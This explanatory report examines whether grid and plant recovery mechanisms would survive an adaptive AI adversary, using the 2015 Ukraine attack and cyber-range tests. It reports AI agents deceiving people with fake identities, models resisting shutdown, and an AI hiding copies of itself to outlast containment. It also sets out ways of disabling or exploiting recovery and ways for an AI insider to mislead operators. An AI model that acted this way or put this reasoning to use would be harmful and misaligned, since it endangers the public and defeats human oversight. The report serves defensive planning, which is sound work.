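# Whether recovery mechanisms designed for accidents survive an adaptive AI adversary

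## How recovery from accidents works and what it assumes

Power grids, industrial plants and financial markets all rely on recovery mechanisms, which are equipment or procedures that stop a failure from spreading or restore service after it. On a grid, switches disconnect a faulty line before the fault damages anything else. In a chemical plant, a dedicated controller stops the process when pressure climbs too high. Some stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall by a set amount. Engineers and regulators designed nearly all of these mechanisms for accidents. Lightning, worn bearings and operator mistakes can do a great deal of damage, but they don't change in response to the mechanisms meant to contain them.

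An adaptive adversary learns how a defence works, plans around it and changes course as the defender responds. Human attackers have done this against power grids and industrial plants, and an AI system working against its own operators might do the same. Nearly all the evidence on whether recovery mechanisms would survive such an adversary comes from human attackers, exercises and design proposals, so any conclusion about an AI is an inference.

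### Recovery times, from milliseconds to months

The fastest protection on a grid comes from protective relays and circuit breakers. A relay measures current, voltage or frequency and, when the readings match those of a fault, signals a breaker, which is a heavy switch, to open and interrupt the current. T&D World's *PNM Line Fault Cleared in 25 Milliseconds with SEL Tech* describes a fault on a New Mexico line where the relays operated within about 2 milliseconds and the breakers cleared the fault within about 24. Ordinary relays and breakers take several times as long, which is still a small fraction of a second.

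When generation falls short of demand, the whole grid's frequency drops. Automatic load shedding then disconnects blocks of customers at preset frequencies, within seconds, until the remaining generators can meet the remaining demand. Control-room staff can also order load shedding themselves, which takes longer but lets them choose who loses power. *Weathering the Storm* (Stockton, 2026), a study of US grid defence for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, says that drastic load shedding in the 2021 Texas winter storm prevented a collapse that could have lasted for weeks.

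Islanding separates part of a grid so that it runs on its own generation. Protection devices can do this within seconds by disconnecting the lines between a troubled region and its neighbours, and operators can do it deliberately if they have warning.

An industrial plant can usually be shut down to a safe state. A safety instrumented system is a controller, separate from normal control, that does this when the process becomes dangerous. It typically acts within seconds, though a large valve can take longer to close. Designers make these systems fail-safe where they can, so a loss of power, signal or function also leads to the safe state. For instance, a spring closes a fuel valve when the air pressure holding it open is lost. A city's electricity supply has no comparable safe state, because switching it off protects the generators but leaves hospitals dependent on their own diesel supplies.

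After a total collapse, operators need a black start, which means restarting the grid from generators that need no outside power. The National Academies' *Enhancing the Resilience of the Nation's Electricity System* (2017) sets out the usual sequence. If a neighbouring grid still has power, operators restore supply inwards from the border with it. If none does, the black-start generators feed a chosen transmission route to other power stations, starting with nuclear plants because they need electricity to shut down safely. Gas pumping stations also come early, since gas-fired plants depend on them for fuel. In some cases operators then build up small islands, each generating as much power as it uses, and synchronise them with the rest of the grid. Restoration takes hours at best.

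Repair by hand takes longest. Line crews can fix wires, poles and small transformers in hours or days if they have access and spares. But manufacturers customise many of the largest transformers for a single site, and the National Academies warn that replacing them could take months or years. Portable transformers shorten the wait. In a 2013 US demonstration, engineers moved three from St. Louis to Houston and installed them in under a week. Repair also includes operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. Until staff have cleaned or rebuilt infected machines, they may have to work without SCADA, the system for monitoring and operating distant equipment from a control room, and send people to inspect that equipment instead.

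The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 triggered most of these mechanisms in one day. In the preliminary chronology from ENTSO-E (2025), the association of European grid operators, the first generators tripped at 12:32:57 and automatic load shedding began about 20 seconds later. Protection devices cut the lines to France at 12:33:21. The whole Iberian system was down 27 seconds after the first generators tripped, but the rest of continental Europe was unaffected. Hydro plants in Spain had begun their black starts by about 13:30, while Portugal's two black-start plants succeeded only at 16:11 and 17:26, after failed attempts. Portugal had its transmission grid back at 00:22 the next day and Spain at about 04:00. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, reported that 99.95 percent of demand was back by 07:00. NESO's *Electricity System Restoration Standard* allows for a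 slower recovery in Britain. It requires the system operator to be able, by 31 December 2026, to restore 60 percent of demand in each region within 24 hours and all of it within five days.

These times determine which mechanisms a person can operate by hand. Spanish operators manually switched their shunt reactors, large coils that pull voltage down. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) found that about 58 percent of the reactors' capacity was in service at 12:32, and that manual switching was too slow to bring in the rest. Nobody can act fast enough to replace a relay, and hardly anyone could replace automatic load shedding. From black start onwards, people can do much of the work, and often do. The defender therefore has to trust machines to run the fast mechanisms on their own, and security depends on who else can access those machines.

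### Faults that do not react

All of these designs rest on the assumption, which engineers rarely need to state, that failures come from a fixed distribution and do not react to the defence. The fixed distribution lets engineers use counts of past failures to forecast future ones. And since failures do not react, a better recovery plan reduces the damage a fault does without changing which fault comes next.

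The US nuclear industry does this counting carefully. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how analysts sort the failures in the regulator's database into five groups of causes: component, design, environment, human and "other". The human group covers accidental actions, poor maintenance, and procedures that were inadequate or not followed. No group covers deliberate attack, which is reasonable because nuclear regulators handle sabotage under separate security rules. But a failure probability from this database therefore applies only to a plant that nobody is attacking.

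Grid experience has the same limit. Stockton points out that none of the large cascading blackouts he reviews stemmed from an attack. Overgrown trees, poor voltage control and failed alarms were enough to cause them. He calls the US grid "superbly structured for peacetime".

The kinds of failure that occur can change even without an adversary. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes the Iberian collapse as the first of its kind. Automatic load shedding operated as designed, but it responds to falling frequency, and rising voltage drove this collapse. ENTSO-E concluded that load shedding could not stop it. Shedding load may even have made the collapse worse, because lightly loaded lines raise voltage. Restoration plans also rely on assumptions, such as a particular transmission route being intact. The National Academies add that utilities can hardly rehearse a full black start, since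 they would have to shut down the grid. Single plants are easier to test, and Digital Substation, a trade site, lists mandatory black-start tests every three years among the lessons of the Iberian investigation.

### Expected loss and worst-case loss

If the assumption holds, the sensible aim is a low expected loss. Write $L(d,f)$ for the loss when design $d$ meets fault $f$, and $P(f)$ for the probability of that fault. The engineer looks for the design that minimises

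$$\sum_f P(f)\,L(d,f).$$

An opponent who knows the design does not draw a fault at random. The opponent has a set $A$ of attacks within reach and picks the most damaging, so the designer has to minimise

$$\max_{a \in A} L(d,a).$$

If an adversary can cause a combination of failures, a risk analysis can no longer discount it as improbable, even if it would happen by chance only once in a million years.

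The two aims can favour different designs. Suppose there are two plans for restarting a dead grid (the numbers are invented). The first sends all the early power down one well-prepared route and takes 10 hours, or 200 hours if that route is out of action, which happens in one blackout in 1,000. The second prepares two routes less thoroughly and takes 15 hours over either. The expected restart time is about 10.2 hours for the first plan and, ignoring the tiny chance that both routes fail, 15 hours for the second. A planner worried about accidents would therefore pick the first. But if an attacker can cut one route, the first plan takes 200 hours and the second still takes 15. If the attacker can cut two, both plans take 200 hours, so preparing the second route doesn't help.

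Much therefore depends on $A$. If it has no limits, every design fails and worst-case reasoning gives no guidance. It is more useful to limit $A$ to what a given opponent could plausibly reach, and then consider the worst case within those limits.

Accident engineering includes some worst-case planning. Grid operators commonly follow an "N-1" rule, which requires the system to survive the loss of any single major component, however unlikely that loss is. But the rule covers only single faults, and an attacker can cause several. The National Academies note that two separate groups breaching a control system at once, in two different ways, would be a rare coincidence, but "a well-prepared mal-actor may seek to create exactly this situation".

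An adaptive adversary has the further advantage of being able to plan a response to each thing the defenders might do. How much this helps depends on how long the recovery mechanism takes. A relay and its breaker finish in a fraction of a second, so an attacker has to have everything in place beforehand. A black start takes hours and many steps, so an attacker who can see the control systems could watch each step and respond to it.

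### Three protections and one shared flaw

Redundancy is where the difference between chance and choice is largest. Suppose that a plant has three protections against the same danger, and that each fails on one demand in 1,000, a demand being an occasion on which the protection has to act. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail together is

$$0.001 \times 0.001 \times 0.001 = 0.000000001,$$

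or once in a billion demands.

Real protections have things in common. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, treats components as likely to fail together when they resemble one another in mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. A common-cause failure is one cause that defeats several supposedly independent protections at once. The standard correction, the beta-factor model, splits each component's failures into an independent part and a shared part, and calls the shared fraction β. If β is 5 percent, the shared cause strikes with probability

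$$0.05 \times 0.001 = 0.00005,$$

or 5 times in 100,000 demands. The independent part adds less than one in a billion. Joint failure is thus 50,000 times likelier than the simple multiplication suggested. The third protection has also become almost worthless, because two would have given about 5.1 in 100,000.

Five percent may be generous. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. The industry's data handbook gave values of β between 5 and 7 percent, and the field data led them to suggest 11 to 20 percent. At 12 percent, their figure for shutdown valves, the three protections in the example fail together 12 times in 100,000 demands. (The simple model is pessimistic in one respect, since it has every shared cause taking out all three units, and a real one may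 spare some.)

The shared fraction also varies with the cause. In one set of nuclear estimates for motor-driven pumps, cited by Ma and colleagues, the chance that a failure takes out two pumps at once is about 1.1 percent overall and about 3.5 percent when the cause is environmental, such as debris or heat. In a deliberate attack, the shared fraction approaches 100 percent if the attacker knows of a flaw common to all three protections and can reach them all. The chance that all three fail when the plant needs them also approaches 100 percent, because the attacker can choose when to create the demand. The figure of one in 1,000 no longer affects the result, which falls short of certainty only because attacks sometimes fail.

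A good safety record is weak evidence that a system can withstand an attacker. Common-cause events in the US nuclear data fell from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about 3 a year in 2017–2020. That decline is evidence about accidents, but a design flaw that no accident has yet triggered does not appear in the data, and an attacker can search for such flaws.

### Pre-empting, disabling and exploiting

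An attacker can defeat a recovery mechanism by acting before it can work (pre-empting it), stopping it from working (disabling it), or using its normal operation to cause harm (exploiting it). A burglar pre-empts the police by leaving a shop within four minutes when they need ten to arrive, disables the burglar alarm by cutting its wire, and exploits the fire alarm by setting it off to unlock the doors. Exploitation is awkward for designers because it depends on the mechanism working properly, so making the mechanism more reliable also makes the attack more reliable.

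Grids have suffered all three by accident. In Spain, the collapse was over before operators could connect the remaining reactors. In the 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada, as Stockton recounts, the alarm system in one control room failed and stayed down until the blackout was over. Relays also disconnected healthy lines, because commonly used relays cannot distinguish the high currents and low voltages of a spreading collapse from those of a fault. Each disconnection put more strain on the remaining lines. An attacker who wanted to cause any of these effects could work from the published investigations.

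MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour called ATT&CK. One of its twelve tactics for industrial control systems is *Inhibit Response Function*, which covers attempts to keep safety systems, protection devices and human operators from responding when something goes wrong. The techniques include suppressing alarms, blocking messages and changing passwords so that responders cannot log in. MITRE also notes that protective functions are dormant most of the time, so everything can look normal after someone has tampered with them. Reliability engineers know that these functions can also fail unnoticed by accident, and Hauge and colleagues separately count the dangerous failures that are discovered only in a test or when the function is actually needed.

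The MITRE tactic fits disabling best. It fits exploiting less well, because the protection does respond and its response causes the damage. Such an attack would more naturally belong under "Impair Process Control" or "Impact", two other tactics on the list.

### Separation, human hands and diversity

Making faults rarer does little against an opponent who causes them on purpose. Limiting which attacks the opponent can carry out can help, and a few long-standing engineering measures might do this.

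Physical separation means that two systems share no cables, switches, computers or power supplies. It is meant to leave an intruder in the office network or the normal control system with no connection to the protection system. A firewall does not provide physical separation, because some traffic still crosses it. Physical separation also does not stop people from carrying things between the systems, such as a maintenance laptop or a software update.

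Human-only actuation means that only a person at the equipment can carry out the action, because no electronic command path exists. It is meant to stop even an attacker who controls every computer on the site from taking that action. A switch with a handle doesn't qualify if it also accepts remote commands, as many do. Working by hand is too slow for anything that must happen in seconds. People also need to know which handle to turn, and they may be relying on instruments that the attacker can falsify. Ukrainian crews resorted to switching by hand after an attack in 2015.

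Diversity means using different designs, makers or physical principles for the same function, so that one flaw does not defeat them all. It targets the shared flaw in the worked example. Ma and colleagues similarly explain that the main purpose of the US requirements for redundant and diverse digital controls in nuclear plants is to keep a single digital failure from taking out several components or functions. An attacker needs three flaws to defeat three diverse protections. Multiplying their failure probabilities would still be a mistake, because an attacker good enough to find the first flaw is more likely than average to find the second, and the three protections may share a supplier or a technician. An AI system that could find software flaws easily would further weaken a defense made of three different software products. It would gain much less if one of the three protections were mechanical,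 such as a spring.

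## What an AI system could bring to an attack on recovery

An AI system could attack a recovery mechanism as an intruder or as an insider. An intruder has to break in from outside, as human hackers do. An insider already has access because the operator deployed it to run the infrastructure or to advise the people who run it. An insider would see and control far more than an intruder, but nearly all the published test results concern intruders.

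### Intruders and insiders

An intruder begins with public information, including investigations of past blackouts, manufacturers' manuals and regulators' restoration standards. After breaking in, it also has the information available to the machines it controls. An office computer might hold staff rosters, drawings and a copy of the restart plan, but it probably won't show which breakers are open. To find that out, the intruder has to reach SCADA or the equipment around it. To open a breaker, it needs to control a machine whose commands the breaker will accept. Each of these moves takes time and can leave traces in a log.

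An AI insider that runs equipment receives live measurements and sends commands as part of its job, so it has no break-in to hide. It could also spend months watching how staff and protective equipment respond to ordinary disturbances, which is the knowledge an adaptive adversary most needs. Attacks on the fastest recovery mechanisms need the most preparation, and an insider has plenty of time to prepare.

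An AI insider that only gives advice can't move a switch, but it can influence which measurements and options reach the operator. If it recommends a restart sequence that is bound to fail, the operator could catch the error only with a view of the grid that doesn't come from the same AI system.

Standard safety analysis works poorly against insiders. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) explain that traditional methods work well when engineers can trace a failure to a broken component. Those methods mostly assume that components do not learn, adapt or develop new capabilities, and AI systems may do all three. Barrett and colleagues prefer a method that treats a plant and its staff as a set of controllers acting on feedback. Analysts list the losses they want to avoid, map who controls what, and look for commands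 that would be dangerous in some circumstances. This can reveal harm that arises while every component works as intended, and can help an operator decide which commands an AI system should never be able to send. They leave aside the separate problem of whether the AI has the goals its developers wanted.

CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and its partners advise organisations not to give AI agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. According to Bloomberg Government's *Cybersecurity Agencies Worldwide Warn About Agentic AI Risks* (2026), they also warned that every component of an agentic system "widens the attack surface". An intruder could therefore target the operator's own AI system and, if it succeeded, gain the insider's view and authority without having to find its own route to the breakers.

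### Test results on industrial systems

In October 2026 the cybersecurity company Frenos published tests of how well ten AI models could plan attacks on industrial systems. Sabin (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* that the company ran nearly 17,000 tests, including 2,520 attempts at a complete attack plan. Frenos gave the models an objective and information about potential targets, and the models had to work out the steps.

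Three of the ten models succeeded in roughly 90 percent of attempts. Three that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded in 17.9 to 31.9 percent. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the strongest foreign one reached 36.2 percent and the strongest US one 5.2 percent. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders cannot tell whether a low-scoring model lacked skill or refused because of its safeguards.

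These tests measured planning from supplied information. No model had to find that information, get into a live network or carry out its plan. Frenos also has a commercial interest in the threat. However, its co-founder, Harry Thomas, told reporters that the researchers had guided the models with a relatively simple setup and that a better one might have raised the scores.

The lower success rates are also less reassuring than they look, because an attacker can ask for many plans. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one good plan in five from the 36.2 percent model would be

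$$1-(1-0.362)^5 \approx 0.89.$$

The 5.2 percent model would need about 42 attempts to reach the same figure. That assumes the attempts are independent, but a model that misunderstands a plant once will probably do so again. The attacker also has to recognise the good plan. Testing the bad ones is risky for everyone, because industrial systems can react badly to unexpected traffic, and Sabin notes that even a failed attack could disrupt operations.

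The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures how well they carry out attacks on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two ranges, a corporate network that takes 32 steps to compromise and an industrial control system that takes seven. Performance rose steadily each time the researchers multiplied the computing budget, and they saw no plateau.

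In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, the industrial range. AISI cautioned against reading much into the failure, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the range. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so. That version also completed the corporate range in 6 of 10 attempts. Both networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them.

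The institute then built harder ranges. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, is a simulated corporate network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, the quickest taking 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing. The testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

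Zero Energy contains no turbines or relays, but it bears on recovery in two ways. First, the April model got stuck in ordinary IT on its way to the industrial equipment, and newer models are much better at ordinary IT. Second, the time matters because an AI system that could break into a utility in five or six hours might start after a blackout began and still get in before the restart was complete. Spain needed more than 15 hours to restore its transmission grid in 2025. A real utility would have people watching, though, and a blackout might cut the connections the intruder needed.

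The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, used Claude to emulate attacks on a cyber-physical model of a water treatment plant. Anthropic reports the laboratory's estimate that reconstructing an attack took three hours instead of several weeks. The researchers had built software that turned plain-language instructions into chains of actions, partly by giving Claude ready-made tools. The result is therefore good evidence that AI saves skilled people time, but weaker evidence about what a model could do against a plant without their help.

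None of these tests had an AI system try to keep infrastructure down while defenders worked to restore it, and no published test appears to have done so. Such a test would need a team carrying out a restart, an AI free to change course as they worked, and a comparison of how long the outage lasted with and without the AI. AISI said in its report on the Cooling Tower result that it was adding active defences to its ranges, but those would test whether a model can get past defenders, which is a different skill from obstructing a repair. Claims that AI could fight a recovery therefore still rest on inference, although the evidence that it can find a way into networks is now strong.

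### Faster attackers or a different kind of opponent

Many security officials think that AI makes familiar attacks faster and more numerous without changing their nature. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert sent to subscribers on 1 December, applies this view to software in which a language model carries out stages of an intrusion. CISA has responded to numerous incidents involving such tools, some of them at critical infrastructure organisations. It concludes that the tools let attackers reach more organisations and try more routes into each, but that the tactics and the targeted vulnerabilities stay the same. It therefore recommends familiar defences: fewer systems exposed to the internet, prompt security updates, divided networks and rehearsed response plans.

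The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has a similar view. Its report *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks but change little about what hostile actors want. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT* (2026), a consultant's commentary on the CISA alert, collects evidence from several investigations. NCSC found that the new tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The tools were also easy to detect. In one case that Google investigated, an AI agent tested its permissions on a cloud service 27 times in 23 seconds, a pace easily distinguished from a person's. NCSC expects the tools to become stealthier.

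Attacks on utilities in the summer of 2026 fit this view fairly well. In August, US officials warned that hackers attacking water systems were using an AI-generated script against a type of device common in critical infrastructure. Sabin (2026), in *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities*, reported that the hackers altered water pressure in some towns and that officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution. Around the same time, according to The Telegraph, hackers backed by Iran caused a four-day shutdown at a British power plant, which did not affect the country's wider supply. It is unclear whether they used AI. Experts told Sabin that AI had mainly cut the time and expertise needed to exploit existing weaknesses.

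If that is all AI does, past human attacks are a good guide to AI ones. A recovery mechanism that withstood skilled human attackers should then withstand AI attackers too, provided it can cope with more of them.

The opposing view is that an AI planner able to study every recovery plan at once would be a different kind of opponent from human teams, which tend to specialise. Learning how one plant works can take months, and few attackers have had reason to learn how a whole region restarts. In TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*, the specialist Thielemann worries that attackers can now feed public technical drawings and process manuals into AI models to learn how a plant's control loops work. Another specialist, Harrington, says that larger groups are already building models focused on cyberattacks, which can draw on the record of earlier attacks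 on industrial systems. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) reports that industrial firms are putting their own engineering problems to public models, and that the security company Kaspersky expects attackers eventually to use the accumulated knowledge against those firms.

A planner with broad knowledge could find combinations of failures that an N-1 check doesn't cover. Suppose that a region's restart depends on 50 pieces of equipment (an invented number). An N-1 check covers the 50 ways of losing one, but there are 1,225 ways of losing two and 19,600 ways of losing three. Conventional software can already simulate cases like these, but somebody first has to work out what the 50 are, and which neighbouring utilities rely on the same gas pipeline, telephone network or repair contractor. That means reading thousands of pages of plans,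 drawings and contracts from many organisations, which suits an AI system well. In the worst-case calculation, the AI system would enlarge the set $A$ of attacks within reach, even if every attack in the set used tactics that CISA has seen before.

Such a planner might also do better during the restart. A grid that comes back as several small islands has several groups of operators, each with its own problems. Copies of an AI system could follow all the groups at once and share what they learned. Unlike human attackers, the copies would not tire over a long restoration. Thomas told Sabin that "AI doesn't have the problem with patience."

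There are good reasons to doubt that this would go smoothly for the attacker. An attack with many steps can fail at many points. Detailed restart plans are often confidential, so an intruder has to steal them. Actual restarts also differ from the plans, as Portugal's failed black starts showed. Neither attackers nor utilities can rehearse a full restart, so both rely on simulations that nobody has fully checked.

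Defenders could also run the same search first and fix the worst combinations. But Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that they cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). One constraint for infrastructure operators is that testing or upgrading a live system can interrupt service, a risk that an attacker can accept far more easily.

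The two views conflict less than they seem to. CISA was describing tools that investigators had found in use, and Ampyx Cyber reports that these run on cheap open models or resold access to commercial ones. The case for a different kind of opponent depends on what stronger models might do. NCSC seems to hold both positions. In *Cyber chief* (2026), it warns of AI-powered attacks on the UK's critical infrastructure within two years, and it followed this in December with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

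For recovery, a large enough increase in speed has much the same effect as a change in tactics. Human attackers who lose their access partway through a restart may not regain it in time to disrupt the process, but an AI system using the same techniques might. Even if CISA is entirely right about tactics, operators would still need to rethink any recovery step whose safety depends on attackers being slow.

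### Hands on site and people who could supply them

An AI system most obviously lacks a physical presence on site. It cannot turn a manual valve, carry a laptop into a locked substation or stop a crew from replacing a damaged part. Capable robots would change this, but only where someone had deployed them and the AI could take them over.

An AI intruder may also lose its view of the system. When staff disconnect infected computers and work by telephone, measurements stop reaching any intruder who relied on those computers. A blackout has a similar effect, because network equipment stops when its batteries run out. An AI system also needs electricity for its own computing. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists data centres, networks, robots, factories and power supply as the things an AI would need to operate on a global scale. An intruder running in a distant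 data centre could survive a regional blackout but lose its foothold in the affected region. An insider might be better off, because the backup power that lets control room operators work through a blackout could also power an AI system installed there.

An AI also lacks unwritten local knowledge, such as which valve sticks or which drawing is out of date. Technicians at the plant have this knowledge, and they are often the ones who do the repairs.

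An AI that cannot act physically could partly make up for this by persuading or deceiving people. It could pose as a manager, hire a contractor who doesn't know the purpose of the job, show operators false readings or send a forged emergency order. It could also get someone to connect an infected device to an isolated network, though an AI already running inside that network would not need to.

There is a little direct evidence of attempts like this. AISI compared two cyber ranges using seven models and 122 runs, and agents acted outside their assigned task in 10 of those runs. Some of this behaviour involved using fake identities to pressure a person, who refused. This shows that a model with a technical goal may try to deceive people without being told to. A single refusal is weak evidence of how often such an approach would work on a tired operator during a blackout.

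People are an unreliable way for an AI system to get physical tasks done. They can refuse, ask a colleague or report the request, and one report may expose the whole attack. Gruetzemacher describes work by Vermeer and Heitzenrater at RAND, a US research organisation, on designing security so that even a superintelligent system has to rely on methods with a significant chance of failure or detection, such as persuasion. A familiar way to raise that chance is to require two people to approve a dangerous action. If each would wrongly agree one time in ten, and they decided independently, both would wrongly agree one time in a hundred. But if both trust the same forged message, their decisions are not independent, so the second person adds protection only by checking the request through a different channel.

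### Response plans for loss of control

It is uncertain whether an AI system would work against its operators. Some AI systems have resisted shutdown in controlled tests. In November 2026 Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI have internal models that are far more powerful than their public ones and have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Neither case involved infrastructure, but both are reasons for planners to consider an AI opponent that no human is directing.

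Researchers call such a situation a loss of control, and planning for it is at an early stage. In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. They also warned that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger. They recommended that developers prepare rapid, flexible containment measures, set out who escalates a problem and when, and practise doing so. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, proposes warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 5, control mechanisms are fundamentally compromised and corrective measures no longer work.

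A second RAND report from 2025, by Vermeer, examines what governments could do as a last resort. Gruetzemacher summarises three options: shutting down the internet worldwide, setting off a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, and releasing other AI systems against the rogue one. Vermeer considers a complete global shutdown particularly difficult. The AI options include a "hunter/killer" program that would seek out and destroy the rogue system, and "digital vermin" that would multiply and compete with it for computing resources. Vermeer is unsure whether the vermin could compete effectively. Gruetzemacher adds that a hunter would probably need to be as unconstrained as its target, which makes it awkward to release.

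Most of these options for stopping an AI system would make it harder to restore power. A worldwide network shutdown could remove many of the communications that grid operators need to coordinate a restart. An electromagnetic pulse strong enough to disable the AI's computers would also threaten the electronics in relays and control rooms. A government that used either might stop the AI and then face a black start with much less working equipment.

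Gruetzemacher's framework separates accidents from adversaries. An accidental loss of control, such as several AI systems driving one another into a spiral, ends once something breaks the connection between them. For these cases he recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic measures, prepared in advance, that interrupt the process and allow a quick reset. He models them on stock-market trading halts, automatic disconnection on power grids and emergency shutdown in nuclear reactors. An adversary, by contrast, "adapts and works against" the response, so he recommends measures that someone with authority orders deliberately and keeps in place until checks confirm that the threat is gone.

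He grades these measures by severity. The mildest affect no more than one data centre. The next shut down networks and larger amounts of computing. The most severe shut down power and production, which would probably harm billions of people through the loss of food, water and medical care. He reserves these for cases where the alternative is humanity's permanent loss of control.

He warns against resetting too early because a contained adversary may still be present. It might, for example, have hidden copies of itself on consumer devices, along with a program that monitors the news for signs that the restrictions are ending. Lifting them would bring back the original threat. He therefore suggests restarting computers in a limited "safe mode" so they can be checked. For power systems, he proposes a physical shutdown under human control that no cyberattack alone can bypass, with two people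 authenticating in person before a restart.

The distinction is useful but hard to apply to a power grid. A relay has to act long before anyone could know whether a fault was accidental, so the fastest mechanisms have to treat every fault the same way. The incident can be classified only later, perhaps before the black start. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that recognising the difference is very important but leaves the method to future work. Falsified instrument readings would make the difference even harder to recognise.

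An adversary could also exploit the practice of keeping a system off until it is safe. Cutting the power may well help to contain an AI system, but if the AI's aim is to keep a city dark, every hour that operators keep the power off to check for it serves that aim. The AI might need only to leave signs of its presence to prolong the checks. Gruetzemacher wants circuit breakers to disconnect by default if someone compromises them, which is sensible for a data centre. On a grid, the same rule could let an attacker cause a blackout by compromising the breaker. A response plan for infrastructure therefore has to limit how long the checks may last and specify which equipment operators can trust enough to restart before the checks are complete.

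## Ukraine 2015: restoring power by hand

On 23 December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers of three regional distribution companies in Ukraine and then tried to keep it off. Crews restored power that evening by driving to substations and closing circuit breakers by hand. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), published by E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, describes these as the first publicly acknowledged power outages to result from a cyberattack. This is also a rare real case of attackers preparing to hinder the recovery before they caused the damage.

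Much of the public detail comes from a US government team that interviewed staff at six Ukrainian organisations. ICS-CERT, the US response team for industrial control systems, published the findings in its alert *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016). The investigators could not examine the technical evidence themselves, but the interviews and the documents they saw supported one another. In 2021 the US government attributed the attack to Russian state hackers, in an update to CISA's public version of the alert.

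### The attack on the recovery

E-ISAC estimated that the attackers had been inside the companies' networks for more than six months. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) dates the first malicious emails to as early as May 2014. The attackers used the time to steal passwords and learn three different control systems, one at each company.

The attackers could then cut the power fairly easily. From about 3:30 p.m., they opened breakers at more than 50 substations, mostly by taking over the operators' own workstations. The attacks on the three companies began within 30 minutes of one another. Some operators could only watch the cursor move across the screen, because their keyboards and mice no longer worked.

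If the attackers had stopped there, the outage might have been short, because operators could have closed the breakers from the control room as soon as they regained control of their computers. To prevent that, the attackers changed passwords so that staff could not log in during the recovery, and they wiped workstations and servers at all three companies. They also corrupted the devices that carried commands from the control room to the substations. E-ISAC calls this step "blowing the bridges", because a company that recovered its workstations still could not have sent commands to those substations. Neither field staff nor the manufacturer could repair the devices, so the companies had to replace them.

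The attackers also targeted power and communications inside the companies. At one company, half an hour before opening the first breaker, they scheduled the main data centre's backup power supply to shut down several hours later. At another, they attacked an internal telephone server and cut off contact with regional offices and substations. Thousands of automated calls flooded a call centre, which Idaho National Laboratory says was out of action for three hours.

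ICS-CERT judged that the attackers wiped computers and corrupted devices to interfere with restoration. This is an inference from the effects and the timing, but a strong one, because neither step was needed to cause the outage. The purpose of the calls is less clear. ICS-CERT found that they hampered customers' reports and the company's own coordination, while E-ISAC thinks the attackers more likely wanted to frustrate customers.

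Most of these steps disabled the recovery. The timed shutdown of the data centre pre-empted part of it, because the attackers had arranged it before the outage began. E-ISAC describes the attackers as "co-adaptive", meaning that they varied their methods to suit each company's defences, but the published accounts don't describe them changing their plan in response to the crews. The case therefore shows how manual restoration fared against an opponent who had anticipated a recovery through the control room, but much less about how it would fare against one who keeps attacking after the crews set out.

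### Why the attackers could not stop the crews

The companies took their SCADA systems offline and sent engineers to the substations. One company, Kyivoblenergo, reported that 30 of its substations had been disconnected for three hours. Idaho National Laboratory reports that the full restoration took six hours.

Someone at a substation can close a breaker without using the control-room computers or the devices the attackers had ruined. The attackers worked remotely and had nobody on site to interfere. The equipment that carried the electricity was also in good condition. Idaho National Laboratory found no excessive damage to the grid or even to the SCADA systems, and the main losses were the communication devices and the wiped hard drives.

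The operators and the attackers also both helped cut off remote access to the breakers. The operators disconnected SCADA, and the attackers could no longer send commands through the communication devices they destroyed. An attacker who cared only about prolonging the outage might have left some of those devices working and used them to reopen breakers after the crews had gone.

The attackers opened the breakers by sending them electronic commands, so the breakers did not have human-only actuation. They came close to it only once they could no longer be operated remotely. A utility that wants to rely on manual restoration therefore needs a quick and certain way to disconnect remote control, as well as handles or buttons on the equipment.

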